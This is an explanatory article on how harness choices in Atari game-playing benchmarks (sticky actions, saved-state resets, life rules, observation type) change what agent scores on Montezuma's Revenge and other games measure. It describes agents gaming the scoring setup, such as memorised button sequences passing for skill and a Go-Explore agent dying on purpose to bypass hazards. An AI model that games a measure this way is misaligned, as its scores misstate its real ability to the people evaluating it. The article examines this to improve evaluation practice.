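# How harness choices change what game-playing evaluations of AI agents measure

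## What does the harness decide in a game-playing test?

Video games are among the standard tests of artificial intelligence. Each game has a goal, a score and a world designed for people, so a program that plays many games well shows some ability to handle tasks nobody wrote it for. The program under test is an agent: it receives information about the game, picks an action, and repeats this until the game ends. The harness is the software that connects the agent to the game. Whoever writes the harness chooses what the agent observes, how often it acts, whether the game waits for it, whether it may return to a saved position, what it may remember and how to count its score. These settings, the amount of play allowed and the number of runs make up the protocol, which is the full set of rules used to produce a score.

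Two groups may publish different scores on the same game because their agents differ, their protocols differ, or both. Research on Atari games, especially Montezuma's Revenge, has the longest record of this problem. The same protocol choices now affect the scores of large language models, which play games through their own harnesses.

### The Arcade Learning Environment

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced the software that became the standard way to test agents on games for the Atari 2600, a home console that went on sale in 1977. The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) runs each game in an emulator, a program that reproduces the console on a modern computer, and adds a layer that turns the game into a problem for a learning agent.

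On each turn of the loop, the ALE gives the agent an observation, by default a single screen image 160 pixels wide and 210 high. The agent responds with one of 18 actions (nine joystick positions, each with or without the button pressed). The emulator then advances the game by one or more frames, each a sixtieth of a second of play. Finally, the ALE reads the game's score and passes any change in it to the agent as a reward. A reinforcement-learning agent adjusts its behaviour over many turns to collect more reward. An episode runs from the start of the game to its end, or to a limit on the number of frames.

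The console's working memory (RAM) holds only 128 bytes, which must store the position of every character, every timer and every counter. The console has no source of randomness, so the same button presses from the same start always produce the same game. Because the machine is so small, the ALE can save its complete state at any point in a game and restore it later. Bellemare and colleagues put the emulator's top speed at 6,000 frames a second, a hundred times faster than a person could play, so researchers could settle on training runs of 200 million frames, or about 38 days of continuous play at normal speed.

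### Montezuma's Revenge

Parker Brothers published Montezuma's Revenge in 1984. The player guides an explorer, Panama Joe, through an underground pyramid in search of treasure, and scores by picking up keys, jewels and tools, opening doors and killing creatures. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) reports that the Atari 2600 version has three levels of 24 rooms each. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, Lintunen and Machado (2026) give a map of the first level and find that, to finish it, the player must visit at least 15 of the 24 rooms, collect three of the four keys, and keep two of those keys until the third-to-last room. Some rooms are dark unless the player has found a torch.

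Most early agents failed to get past the first room. Joe has to climb down a ladder, cross on a rope, climb down a second ladder, jump over a skull that rolls back and forth along the floor, and climb a third ladder to a key. The agent gets no reward until Joe takes the key. Joe loses a life if he steps off a platform or touches the skull, and after taking the key he must go all the way back up to open one of two doors. Lintunen and Machado count about 70 decisions between the start and the key.

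Most learning agents begin by acting at random and build on whatever happens to earn a reward. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018) explains why that fails here by writing the chance of reaching the key as a product:

p(key) = p(first ladder) × p(rope) × p(second ladder) × p(skull) × p(third ladder)

If each stage succeeded one time in ten, the whole route would succeed once in 100,000 attempts. The paper reports that uniformly random play earns one reward in about half a million steps. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) gives a similar rate of one key every few hundred thousand steps, and says a random player leaves the room once every few million steps.

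The historical starting point is the Deep Q-Network (DQN), which DeepMind presented in 2015. It learned from screen images and matched human players on a large share of the Atari games, using the same design for all of them. On Montezuma's Revenge, however, Google DeepMind's reference implementation of DQN still had a median score of 0 after 200 million frames of training, according to Lintunen and Machado. *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that A3C, a later learning method, also scored a steady 0 after more than 200 million frames, and that its agent tended to die almost at once.

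These zeros probably occurred because rewards were too rare for the method to learn from. At one decision every four frames, 200 million frames contain 50 million decisions. A purely random player would reach the key roughly a hundred times in that span, so the zeros don't prove that the agents never came near it.

Those results are now out of date. In October 2026 Lintunen and Machado reported a median score of 5,108 for their agent Wayfarer, against 4,753 for the human reference player and 0 for DQN. They note that the DQN runs used different settings, which may have favoured DQN. The gap between the two agents is so wide that this hardly matters, but when scores are closer, a difference in settings can determine which agent looks better.

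### A different setting makes a different task

Why should a setting matter so much, if the game on the cartridge stays the same? Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, answers this by matching the ALE's options to the mathematics of reinforcement learning. The theory describes a task as a partially observable Markov decision process, which has seven parts:

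- a set of states X, the true situations the game can be in
- a set of actions A
- a distribution ρ₀ over starting states
- a transition function P, which gives the probability of each next state after an action
- a reward function R
- a set of observations Ω
- an observation function O, which gives the probability of each observation in a given state

It is tempting to suppose that the cartridge fixes all seven. In practice the harness has a hand in nearly every one.

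With the usual image settings, the harness holds each action for four frames, merges the last two of those frames into one picture, and stacks the four latest pictures as the agent's input. That input covers about a quarter of a second of play, and an agent without its own memory has no access to anything earlier. Another setting replaces the picture with the 128 bytes of RAM, which gives the agent very different knowledge of the same game. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) points out that those bytes and the joystick input are enough to predict what the emulator will do next.

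The action set also varies. Most software libraries by default remove joystick positions that have no separate effect in a given game, which cuts the action set from 18 to 8 in the shooting game Phoenix. This default doesn't affect Montezuma's Revenge, because all 18 actions are listed for it on the *MontezumaRevenge* documentation page from the Farama Foundation, which now maintains the ALE. The same difference in protocol can therefore be harmless in one game and large in another, so judging its effect requires knowing the game.

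The starting state and the transitions depend on how much randomness the harness adds to a deterministic machine. A common method makes the agent wait for a random number of frames, up to 30, before it may act. *Reinforcement Learning via Reasoning from Demonstration* (2020) used delays of up to 400 frames in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so that the player's character might meet the skull at any point of its patrol. The player then has to watch the skull instead of learning the timing of a single jump. Sticky actions, which make the emulator sometimes repeat the previous action, change the transitions themselves. According to Farama Foundation's *Environments* page, the ALE registers every game under two names, one with sticky actions at a probability of 0.25 and a four-frame action repeat, the other with neither. The game's title alone therefore does not identify which version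 a paper used.

Many harnesses change a game's rewards by clipping each one to the range from −1 to 1, so that one set of learning parameters can serve all games. An agent trained this way gets the same signal from a small reward as from a large one. The ALE can also misread the score. *First return, then explore* (2020), the paper on an agent called Go-Explore, reports that the counter in Montezuma's Revenge rolls over past one million points and that the ALE counted this as a reward of minus one million. The Go-Explore team patched the error, which no earlier agent had scored nearly high enough to trigger.

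### What a lost life costs

The rule for ending an episode is the clearest example of how a harness choice can change what counts as good play. Montezuma's Revenge gives the player five lives in this setting, and the skull in the first room disappears after one collision. An agent with lives to spare can run into the skull, lose a life and then walk across an empty floor. *Reinforcement Learning via Reasoning from Demonstration* ended its first-room task at the first lost life, so the same move would end the attempt. The paper warned against comparing its results with earlier ones, because even a second life makes the room much easier to leave. Averaging over more runs cannot turn a success rate under one rule into an estimate of the success rate under the other.

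Go-Explore ran into the same issue much further into the game. One version of the agent learned to die on purpose to get past hazards or return quickly to a room's entrance, since dying doesn't lower the score. It then often reached the treasure room on its last life, where a bug in the ALE's version of the game blocks the way to the next level. The researchers ended that agent's episodes at the first death and argued, reasonably, that this avoided the bug without making the game simpler. But the agent could no longer use deaths to its advantage, so it was solving a somewhat different problem from an agent that plays out all its lives.

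Libraries have different defaults for this rule. According to Castro, Gymnasium and Dopamine, two widely used packages, end an episode only when the game is over, while CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3 end it at each lost life. A researcher who switches from one pair to the other therefore changes the task, even if every other setting stays the same. Castro also trained DQN under different settings, with five runs for each, and found that action repeat, the number of stacked images, the action set and the life rule could each change its scores substantially. Years earlier, Machado and colleagues had complained that researchers were comparing scores from different protocols, partly because rerunning older agents under matching rules takes so much computing time.

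A full account of the task also has to include two settings that are not among the seven parts, which describe the game mathematically. One is the budget, or how much the agent may play, which has ranged in Atari research from 400,000 frames to 200 million. The other is whether the agent may restore saved positions and start again from the middle of a game.

### Permissions while learning and permissions while being scored

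A harness may give an agent a larger budget or access to saved positions only while it learns, or during the scored game as well. The agent's score supports different claims in each case.

Bellemare and colleagues tested both kinds of agent in the original ALE paper. Their learning agents practised for 5,000 episodes, and their score was the average over 500 more with learning switched off. Their planning agents did not practise. Before each move of the scored game, a planner used the emulator to try out possible futures, then went back and chose the most promising action. This took about 15 seconds for each twelfth of a second of play. On Asterix, the better planner scored 290,700 and the best learner 987. This does not show that the planner was more skilful in the ordinary sense, because it could look ahead in the actual game and the learner could not. Looking ahead did not help on Montezuma's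 Revenge, where both planners scored 0.0, the best learner averaged 10.7, and random play scored 0.3. The stronger planner tried 500 continuations per move, none longer than five seconds of play, which was evidently too few to reach the key.

*Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* describes an agent that had a privilege during training. Its training episodes began from positions that a human player had already reached, which spared it the long search for the first reward. If such an agent then plays from the ordinary start without help, its score is sound evidence that the trained agent can play the game. The score is much weaker evidence of whether the agent could have found the route alone, which was the main thing researchers wanted to know when they chose the game as a test of exploration.

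Training and scoring are not always separate phases. Lintunen and Machado score each run by its average over the last tenth of training, while the agent is still learning. When the phases are separate, their rules can differ. DQN's training episodes ended at each lost life, but its scored episodes ran for the whole game, so it got a hint about death in training that was not part of the scoring rules. Researchers may also use privileged access that the agent never has. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* read the room number from RAM only to map where its agents had been, so the statement that a study "used RAM" does not show whether the access helped the agent.

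For each setting below, then, it matters both what the rule was and when it applied.

| Setting | Question it raises |
|---|---|
| Added randomness, such as sticky actions | Could the agent have scored by replaying a memorised sequence? |
| Restoring saved positions | Can the agent get there from the start, or only carry on from there? |
| Action repeat, time limits and pausing | How fast must the agent decide, and how long may it play? |
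| Screen image or RAM | Did the agent have to work out the situation from the picture? |
| Demonstrations and built-in knowledge of the game | How much of the solution came from people? |
| Lives and the end of an episode | What does a mistake cost? |
| Budget, number of runs and choice of average | How much practice lies behind the score, and how typical is it? |
| Memory and tools around a language model | How much of the play is the model's own? |

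## Can a memorised sequence of button presses pass for skill?

In the original ALE, a memorised sequence of button presses could pass for skill. For a while, a program that did little more than replay its best game to date outscored the best learning agents on most Atari titles. This weakness came from how the games produced randomness. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games*, explain that Atari programmers commonly generated random-looking numbers with a short routine whose starting value they had to write into the cartridge. To stop every game from unfolding identically, they ran the routine once per frame, including during the title screen. People wait an unpredictable moment before starting to play, so the routine had reached a different number each time. Other games based their randomness on the player's moves. Both methods relied on human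 players being unable to repeat their timing or moves exactly.

A computer program can replay a memorised sequence of button presses, and doing so is more reliable in the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) than on an Atari console. Machado and colleagues report that resetting the console can leave its timers and memory in several configurations, and that the ALE contains code to remove this variation, so every episode starts from the same state.

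An agent can score by open-loop play, executing a fixed sequence of actions without reacting to what happens in the game. A closed-loop agent chooses each action based on what it observes. In a deterministic game both can end with the same score, so the score alone doesn't show which kind of play produced it.

### The Brute

Machado and colleagues describe an algorithm, the Brute, that exploits this on purpose. It stores every game it has played as a branching tree, in which each branch is a history: the exact series of actions and observations so far. Because the game is deterministic, trying an action once from a given history reveals its result for good. After each episode the Brute works backwards from the end of the game along the path it has just played, and updates its estimate of the best total it can reach from each point:

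q(h, a) = r + max over b of q(h′, b)

Here h is the history so far, a is an action, r is the reward that follows, h′ is the new history and b is any action available next. Actions the Brute has never tried count as minus infinity, so the estimate never exceeds what it has already achieved. The Brute never interprets the picture on the screen. In the next episode it follows the best path it knows, occasionally taking a random action in case that leads to a better one. It does this less often at points it has visited many times.

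The researchers compared the Brute on five games with DQN and a simpler learner, Sarsa(λ) with Blob-PROST features, which values actions by adding up weights for the relative positions of coloured blobs on the screen. Each agent trained for 50 million frames, and its score was its average over the last 100 episodes. The Brute and Sarsa had 24 runs each and DQN had five. The researchers then repeated the experiment with sticky actions at a probability of 0.25.

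| Game | Brute, sticky off | Brute, sticky on | Sarsa, off | Sarsa, on | DQN, off | DQN, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

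Without added randomness, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders. With it, the Brute lost between 62% and 96% of its score on every game except Freeway, where its score was already near zero. DQN's scores changed by between −11% and +2%.

The Brute practised under sticky actions in the second set of runs, so its failure there can't be explained only by a change of setting between practice and testing. When the emulator repeats actions at random, exact histories rarely recur, so a tree of them stops being useful.

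The Brute also lost to both learners on Beam Rider, Freeway and Seaquest with no randomness. How much determinism helps a memoriser depends on the game, but it was often enough to win. Machado and colleagues cite an earlier comparison, under another protocol, in which the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

### Random starting points

The obvious fix for memorisation is to vary how each game starts. Hausknecht and Stone tested this on 61 games with two agents whose neural networks came from an evolutionary search, which breeds networks and keeps those that score well. One agent had evolved on fully deterministic games and was known to memorise action sequences. The other had evolved on the same games while making a random move one time in 200, and it scored lower on deterministic games but tolerated disturbance better. Hausknecht and Stone were looking for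 a kind of randomness that would lower the memorising agent's score without affecting the other's.

Hausknecht and Stone first inserted between 0 and 499 do-nothing actions, or no-ops, at the beginning of each game. This changed the memorising agent's score on every game except Pitfall, where it scored zero either way. But it also greatly lowered the scores of the agent that had evolved with randomness, and they suspected the method was too harsh.

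The more common limit of 30 no-ops is less demanding. It defeats an agent that has memorised one sequence from one start, but after the opening the game is as deterministic as before. The limit allows at most 31 different openings, so an agent with enough practice can memorise a sequence for each. Machado and colleagues say that methods like the Brute still do well under this rule, and that the waiting makes no difference in Freeway.

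With human starts, the harness begins each scored episode from a position picked at random from a fixed list, usually taken from a recording of a person playing. The agent may then face situations it would never have reached alone, which makes the test broader. Memorising is still possible, because the list is finite and the game is deterministic after each start. Another drawback is that the choice of positions affects the scores. For example, an agent can win 21 points in a full game of Pong, but starting late in the match makes that impossible.

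Neither method interferes with timing once play has begun, so random starts still allow tricks that rely on precise timing. Machado and colleagues mention one in Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid of cubes and an agent can exploit a bug with a perfectly timed sequence of actions.

To disturb timing, the randomness has to continue through the whole episode. Hausknecht and Stone tried two ways of doing this. The first, replacing some actions with random ones, ruined the memorising agent's performance even at a rate of one in 200. But this method can be unfair, since in Q\*bert one random hop can send the player off the edge. The second, repeating the agent's previous action, hurt the memorising agent just as much and barely affected the other agent. Hausknecht later joined Machado's team, which made the second method the recommended standard.

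### How sticky actions work

Let s be the stickiness, the probability of a repeat. On every frame the emulator makes an independent random draw:

- with probability 1 − s, it executes the action the agent has just chosen
- with probability s, it executes again the action it executed on the previous frame

If the agent is already holding the joystick to the right and keeps holding it, the draw changes nothing, because both actions are the same. Stickiness matters only when the agent switches. A new action then takes effect after a delay of k frames with probability

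P(delay = k) = sᵏ(1 − s)

The delay in frames follows a geometric distribution with mean s/(1 − s). (In the formula printed in the 2017 paper, s and 1 − s are swapped.) At the usual s = 0.25, 75% of switches take effect immediately, about 19% are one frame late, about 5% are two frames late, and under 2% are later still. The mean delay is a third of a frame, or about 1/180 of a second.

The agent can also choose a different action while it waits. Machado and colleagues again use Q\*bert as an example. A player who has pressed towards the edge of the pyramid can let go before landing, and the old action will probably end before it causes another hop. Under a rule that delayed every action by a random amount, the old action would continue until the delay ended, whatever the player did in the meantime.

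A memorised route with n switches, each of which must land on its exact frame, succeeds with probability 0.75ⁿ. That is about 5.6% for ten switches and about 0.3% for 20. *Decoupled Q-Chunking* (2025) gives a general form of this expression. If a system departs from its predictable behaviour with probability ε at each step, a fixed sequence of h actions runs as planned with probability (1 − ε)ʰ⁻¹, so the value of an open-loop plan becomes less certain as the plan gets longer.

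Real routes are more forgiving, because few moves need an exact frame. A player who starts walking along a safe platform one frame late has usually lost nothing. If each switch may arrive up to d frames late, it succeeds with probability 1 − sᵈ⁺¹, and the odds improve quickly:

| Lateness each switch can tolerate | Route with 10 switches survives | Route with 20 switches survives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6% | 0.3% |
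| 1 frame | 52% | 28% |
| 2 frames | 85% | 73% |
| 3 frames | 96% | 92% |

These figures leave out errors carried over from earlier switches, so they make a long open-loop route look better than it is. A late turn leaves the character slightly out of place, and the next jump begins from there. If the character moves at a steady speed and nothing corrects its position, the errors from 20 switches add up to a typical displacement of about three frames' worth of movement. Walls and the ends of ladders can remove some of this error, since a character pushed against a wall ends up in the same spot however late it set off. A closed-loop agent can correct the rest by looking at the screen, but a fixed sequence can't.

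### What randomness still leaves open

An open-loop method can still work under mild randomness if the game tolerates small errors. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) introduced a benchmark based on the Sonic the Hedgehog games, in which the harness delays an action by a single frame with probability 0.25. One of its baselines, JERK, ignores the screen. It tries action sequences, keeps a running average of the reward each has earned, and replays the best ones more and more often. JERK averaged 1,904 points on the test levels, against 1,489 for PPO, a widely used neural-network learner that started each level untrained. Rainbow, a stronger successor to DQN, reached 2,749, and human players 7,438. In Sonic the reward grows as the character moves right, so a sequence that goes slightly wrong still earns something. The same method would probably do much worse on Montezuma's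 Revenge, where a missed jump over the skull loses a life before the player can reach the key.

Sticky actions also randomise only part of the game. *STORI* (2025), a benchmark that sorts environments by their type of randomness, classes unmodified Atari as deterministic and notes that sticky actions affect only the parts of the game that the agent's actions can influence. In Montezuma's Revenge, the layout of the rooms and the position of the key stay the same, so an agent that has memorised the whole map can still rely on it when the harness turns sticky actions on.

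Memorisation at this level is common, and added randomness is poor at exposing it. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) trained agents on sets of small mazes and tested them on unseen ones. Agents trained on only ten mazes earned the maximum reward on those mazes but did badly on new ones. In a harsher version, the researchers randomly made the reward for each object in the training mazes positive or negative, so there was no rule to learn. Agents with few training mazes still scored close to the maximum on them, which only memorisation could explain. Random starting positions and sticky actions at 0.25 did not reliably prevent this memorisation or reveal it in testing. A good score under sticky actions is therefore evidence that an agent does not depend on exact timing, but testing whether it could handle an unfamiliar pyramid would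 require new levels.

### What happens to agents that do react

Most learning agents also score lower under sticky actions. *Dopamine* (Castro, Moitra and colleagues, 2018) compared DQN and Rainbow with the setting on and off, and scores usually fell when it was on. However, Rainbow's score on Space Invaders rose, and in the table above DQN also gained slightly on Seaquest and Space Invaders. DQN's gains were smaller than the spread between its runs and may be chance. The paper does not explain Rainbow's gain. One guess is that the extra randomness led the agent into situations from which it learned something useful.

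Rainbow stayed ahead of DQN under both settings. That ranking matters more for research than the absolute scores, since researchers usually want to show that one method beats another. But rankings can change when several settings change together. On Seaquest, with the settings from each agent's original paper, C51 (another descendant of DQN) led by a wide margin and IQN trailed Rainbow. With Dopamine's common settings, IQN led from early in training. Those settings added sticky actions but also changed the life rule and the rate of random exploration, so sticky actions alone can't be assumed to explain the reversal.

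Scores on Montezuma's Revenge can fall steeply when timing becomes uncertain. In its notes on the code for its single-demonstration method, OpenAI reports an agent that scored 74,500 in the ordinary game, 10,000 under sticky actions, and 8,400 with one action in 100 chosen at random. OpenAI called it "reasonably robust", and 10,000 points is far more than a broken sequence could earn. But sticky actions, which make the timing only slightly uncertain, cut the score by 87%. The agent evidently had some ability to react but also relied heavily on the game unfolding as it had in practice. Asking whether it had memorised or learned is therefore too crude, and comparing the scores with and without the added uncertainty is more informative than looking at either alone.

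Sticky actions have since become a normal part of Atari research. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) uses them across 57 games, and so does *OPTS-TTPO* (2026), a study of tree search in training. They are still optional, though, and a prominent 2026 result comes from runs without them.

### The 400-point route of 2026

Weng (2026), in *Learning Beyond Gradients*, reports an experiment in which Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, used GPT-5.4 to write programs that play Atari games. Codex ran each program, studied the logs and replays, and edited the code to play better, without training a neural network. The experiment covered 57 games, with three runs per game for each of two kinds of input, or 342 runs in total, all without human hints. Each run was limited to 20 million frames, and the instructions prohibited reading the game's source code or hidden state. They also fixed two settings that matter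 here: sticky actions were off, and each action lasted one frame.

An earlier, separate attempt at Montezuma's Revenge had brought the character closer to the key without scoring. In the large batch, one of the three runs that used the screen image reached 400 points. Weng describes the result as a "repaired" replay and as basically open-loop. It is a list of 86 macro-actions, or short blocks of joystick input, that takes 1,769 steps, just under 30 seconds at one frame per step. It runs on one random seed, number 10001, which fixes the program's random choices. Anyone who runs the published file should get the same score in the same number of steps.

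That repeatability depends on the harness. With sticky actions on, the same file would produce a different game on nearly every run. If all 85 changes from one macro-action to the next had to happen on their exact frames, the route would work about once in 40 billion attempts. If each could happen up to two frames late, it would work about one time in four, ignoring any accumulated drift. The true figure depends on how much delay the route can tolerate, and Weng's article gives the score only with sticky actions off.

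In the reproduction notes, Weng calls the run "a boundary case" and warns that "it should not be read as a general Montezuma policy". Weng presents it in the article as a counterexample to the method's successes, because an ordinary hand-written program has trouble with a route that requires actions timed to the game and a way to recover from mistakes. Weng also acknowledges that such programs can overfit to particular seeds, and recommends testing on several.

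Without supervision, Codex found a sequence worth 400 points in a game where DQN's median score was zero after ten times as many frames. This is good evidence that Codex can search for a scoring sequence, but weak evidence that it can play the game. The score is also modest, at less than a tenth of the human reference. In 2017, the Sarsa learner in Machado and colleagues' benchmark had already averaged 521 points under sticky actions after 50 million frames, although its results varied greatly from run to run.

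With sticky actions off, a score can come from either a memorised sequence of button presses or a program that reacts to the game. In the same article, Weng describes a reactive program for Breakout that tracks the ball, predicts where it will land and moves the paddle there. It reached the maximum of 864 points in each of three episodes. In these two cases, readers can tell which kind of program produced the score only because Weng describes how each one works.

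### Are sticky actions an artificial handicap?

No real joystick drops the player's input on one frame in four. A critic could say that hitting an exact frame is a genuine ability, and that a harness which takes it away is no longer testing the game as it was sold. Hausknecht and Stone concede part of this, writing that any randomness imposed from outside the game will necessarily make a learning agent worse. Machado and colleagues wanted a method that would not hinder agents that don't rely on determinism, but they did not fully succeed. Their Sarsa learner lost between 10% and 19% of its score on four of the five games.

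No human player can press a button on the same frame every time, and the programmers of these games relied on that variation to make them unpredictable. An agent playing on an emulator can time every press perfectly, so it avoids a difficulty that every person has faced. Sticky actions restore a small amount of this imprecision, a third of a frame on average, which is much less than the ordinary variation in a person's timing.

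Machines that act in the physical world face the same uncertainty. In *Physical Atari* (2026), a robot moves an unmodified joystick while the game keeps running at 60 frames a second, so that researchers can study time delays and other effects that simulations leave out. The programmer John Carmack describes a similar robot in Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025), a talk in which he criticises AI research for being too comfortable in turn-based simulations. Sticky actions imitate delay crudely, but any laboratory can apply exactly the same amount, whereas real delays vary with the hardware.

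A route that works only in a deterministic game is weak evidence that an agent can play the game, but it does show that a program can find a solution. Go-Explore separated the two tasks. It first searched for routes in a deterministic emulator, then trained an agent to follow them under random disturbance. The search also relied on being able to return to any promising position without replaying the game up to that point.

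## What changes when the agent can return to a saved position?

When the harness restores a saved position (a state reset), Panama Joe is back where he stood, the skull is at the same point in its patrol, and the keys, lives and score have their old values. An agent allowed to use resets can retry a failed jump from the moment before it as often as it likes, without replaying the route that led there.

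The effect of a reset depends partly on whether the harness also restores the emulator's random-number generator. If it does, sticky actions occur at the same steps after every reset, and the game is in effect deterministic again. If the generator keeps running, each new try gets fresh random draws. A protocol that allows resets therefore needs to specify whether it restores the generator.

### One long run or many short ones

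Suppose a route has several hard steps in a row, an agent succeeds at each one time in ten, and any failure sends it back to the start. For n steps with success rate p, the average number of tries at single steps before the agent completes the route is

- without saved positions: (p⁻ⁿ − 1) / (1 − p)
- with a saved position after every success: n / p

| Hard steps in a row | Tries without saved positions | Tries with saved positions |
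|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 1,110 | 30 |
| 5 | 111,110 | 50 |
| 10 | about 11 billion | 100 |

If the agent can return to a saved position after each failure, it can finish a five-step route by getting lucky once on each step, however many tries that takes, rather than five times in a row.

The example assumes that the agent knows when it has made progress. In Montezuma's Revenge, the score is the same whether the agent is halfway to the first key or in a useless corner. And if the agent saves while Joe is falling to his death, he dies in every continuation from that save. So a search with resets still needs a rule for choosing which positions to keep and return to, and the methods below differ mainly in that rule.

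### Planners that search during the scored game

The two planners in the original ALE paper used resets before every move and still scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge. In 2015 Lipovetzky, Ramírez and Geffner did better with planners that discard positions containing nothing new. The simplest form of their rule keeps a position only if at least one byte of the console's memory holds a value it has not held before in the same search. There are 128 bytes with 256 possible values each, so at most 32,768 positions can pass. Discarding near-duplicates lets the planner look further ahead. One of their planners scored 540 points. *Go-Explore* (2019) cites 5,600 for a later planner, Fractal Monte Carlo. A 2016 bachelor's thesis had already reached 14,900, the most a player can score without finishing the first level. However, its planner used rules written for this game, such as a penalty for opening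 certain doors.

Like the ALE planners' scores, these scores depend on looking ahead in the actual game, so they measure something different from a trained network's score. The planner keeps no skill between games, so it has to search again from the first move of each one, and it can't play without a copy of the game to search in.

Returning to saved positions to try out moves is reasonable in a task where a perfect simulator is available at the time of use. A chess program can compute exactly what the board will look like after any move, and nobody objects when it looks ahead. But a planner's score of 5,600 on Montezuma's Revenge is little evidence of how well it would play without the emulator.

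### How Go-Explore searches

Go-Explore uses resets during training but not in the scored game. Its developers at Uber began by identifying two faults in how earlier agents explored. Many of those agents earned a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, which could lead to a fault the developers call detachment. *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Lehman, Clune and Stanley, 2018) gives the example of an agent that starts between two mazes, explores half of the west one, then wanders into the east one and explores all of it. By then it has used up the bonus on the path into the west maze, and it has no record that half of that maze remains unexplored. The second fault is derailment, in which an agent that keeps making random moves to explore often fails to get back to a distant place, so it can't explore from there.

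The search avoids both faults by keeping an archive of places and separating the return from the exploring. *First return, then explore* describes the cycle:

1. Choose a cell from the archive at random, with better odds for promising ones. A cell is a group of similar positions, represented by the best one found so far.
2. Load the saved position for that cell.
3. Take 100 random actions from there, with a 95% chance at each step of repeating the previous action, so that the character moves in a consistent direction.
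4. Add every new cell encountered to the archive. If the search has reached a known cell with a higher score or by a shorter route, replace the old entry.

This phase uses no neural network. The program shrinks each screen to a tiny grey picture and assigns two positions to the same cell if their pictures match. In the 2018 version, the picture was 11 by 8 pixels with eight shades of grey. This usually groups positions a few pixels apart and separates positions in different rooms.

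The search produces a list of actions for each cell, and these lists work only in a deterministic game. The second phase, which the developers call robustification, uses these recordings to train a network that can react. It uses the backward algorithm, which starts practice near the end of a recorded run and moves the starting point earlier as the agent improves. This phase therefore also depends on resets. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, which introduced the algorithm, acknowledges that it needs more control over the environment than rival methods of learning from demonstrations. For the final results, the team turned on sticky actions during this phase and in all testing.

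The recordings averaged 24,758 points on Montezuma's Revenge across 50 searches, and the networks trained on them averaged 43,791 across five runs. The networks could outscore the recordings partly because each training run had ten recordings to learn from and could take the best from each. The best earlier result under sticky actions was 11,618.

### What domain knowledge added

The team also ran a version in which people defined the cells. A cell was a combination of Joe's position, the room, the level and the keys he held, which small hand-written programs read off the screen. The rule for choosing cells used the same facts. Its weight for a cell in Montezuma's Revenge was

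0.1^(L − l) × (W + (2 − h)/10 + k)

where L is the highest level reached so far, l is the cell's own level, W is a general weight that favours promising cells, h is the number of horizontal neighbours (up to two) already in the archive, and k is 1 for the cell with the most keys at its location and 0 otherwise. A cell one level behind the front therefore had a tenth of the weight of an otherwise identical cell on the newest level, and a cell at the edge of the explored area had more weight than one in the middle.

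With this help, the trained networks averaged 1,731,645 points, about 40 times the score without it. On Pitfall, a game with 255 rooms and very few rewards, the average rose from 6,954 to 102,571. The networks still played from the screen image alone, so the added knowledge affected only the search and the recordings it produced. It gave the program the information that rooms, levels and keys matter, which a person knows from understanding the game, but no directions on where to go.

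### Was the game "solved"?

Lehman and colleagues announced in November 2018 that Go-Explore had solved Montezuma's Revenge. By "solved" they meant that its networks reliably finished all three distinct levels, after which the game repeats with small changes. The networks averaged 469,209 points with domain knowledge and 35,410 without, and one reached level 159. The team tested them with random waits of up to 30 frames at the start and no sticky actions.

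Some researchers soon objected that the networks should be tested with sticky actions, as the agents in the comparison had been. When the team tested the existing networks that way, the score of the version without domain knowledge fell from 35,410 to 19,540. After retraining with sticky actions, the averages were 33,836 without domain knowledge and 281,264 with it. The first score had been inflated, but a network trained with sticky actions did almost as well under them, which largely answered the complaint about testing.

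The objection to the training was harder to answer. Go-Explore had explored a version of the game that it could rewind and that always responded the same way to the same actions. Earlier agents had learned without either advantage. Critics said the team had solved an easier problem by something close to exhaustive search, then copied the solution into a network. They also suspected that the 11-by-8 picture was tuned to Montezuma's Revenge, where most of what changes on the screen is the player's character, Joe.

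The weakest of these objections is that Go-Explore is exhaustive search. The planners could also reset the game, but without rules written specifically for it they never got past a few thousand points. There are far too many possible combinations of Joe, skulls, keys and doors to try them all, and Go-Explore made progress because it grouped them into cells that left out most of their differences. On determinism, the team argued that nearly all reinforcement learning happens in simulators, that almost any simulator can be made deterministic and resettable, and that only the final network has to cope with uncertainty.

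Their later papers changed the method as well as the argument:

| Go-Explore on Montezuma's Revenge | Without domain knowledge | With domain knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| November 2018, random waits only | 35,410 | 469,209 |
| The same networks under sticky actions | 19,540 | not given |
| Retrained with sticky actions | 33,836 | 281,264 |
| First paper, 2019 | 43,763 | 666,474 |
| Final version, resets in training | 43,791 | 1,731,645 |
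| Final version, return by a learned policy | not given | 97,728 |

In the final version, a program sets the size and shades of the tiny picture during each search. It tries different values on a sample of recent screens and selects those that spread the screens evenly over a suitable number of cells. This removed the suspicion that the settings were tuned by hand, and it helped on Pitfall, where searches using the fixed picture had found no reward.

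The meaning of "solved" also changed. In *First return, then explore*, it means scoring above the average human, which is 4,753 points on Montezuma's Revenge. The 2018 announcement used a human expert score of 34,900, which its result without domain knowledge only just passed. By either definition, it is fair to credit Go-Explore with producing networks that play the game very well. But the 2018 announcement claimed too much about exploring a world that an agent can't rewind.

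### Returning without a reset

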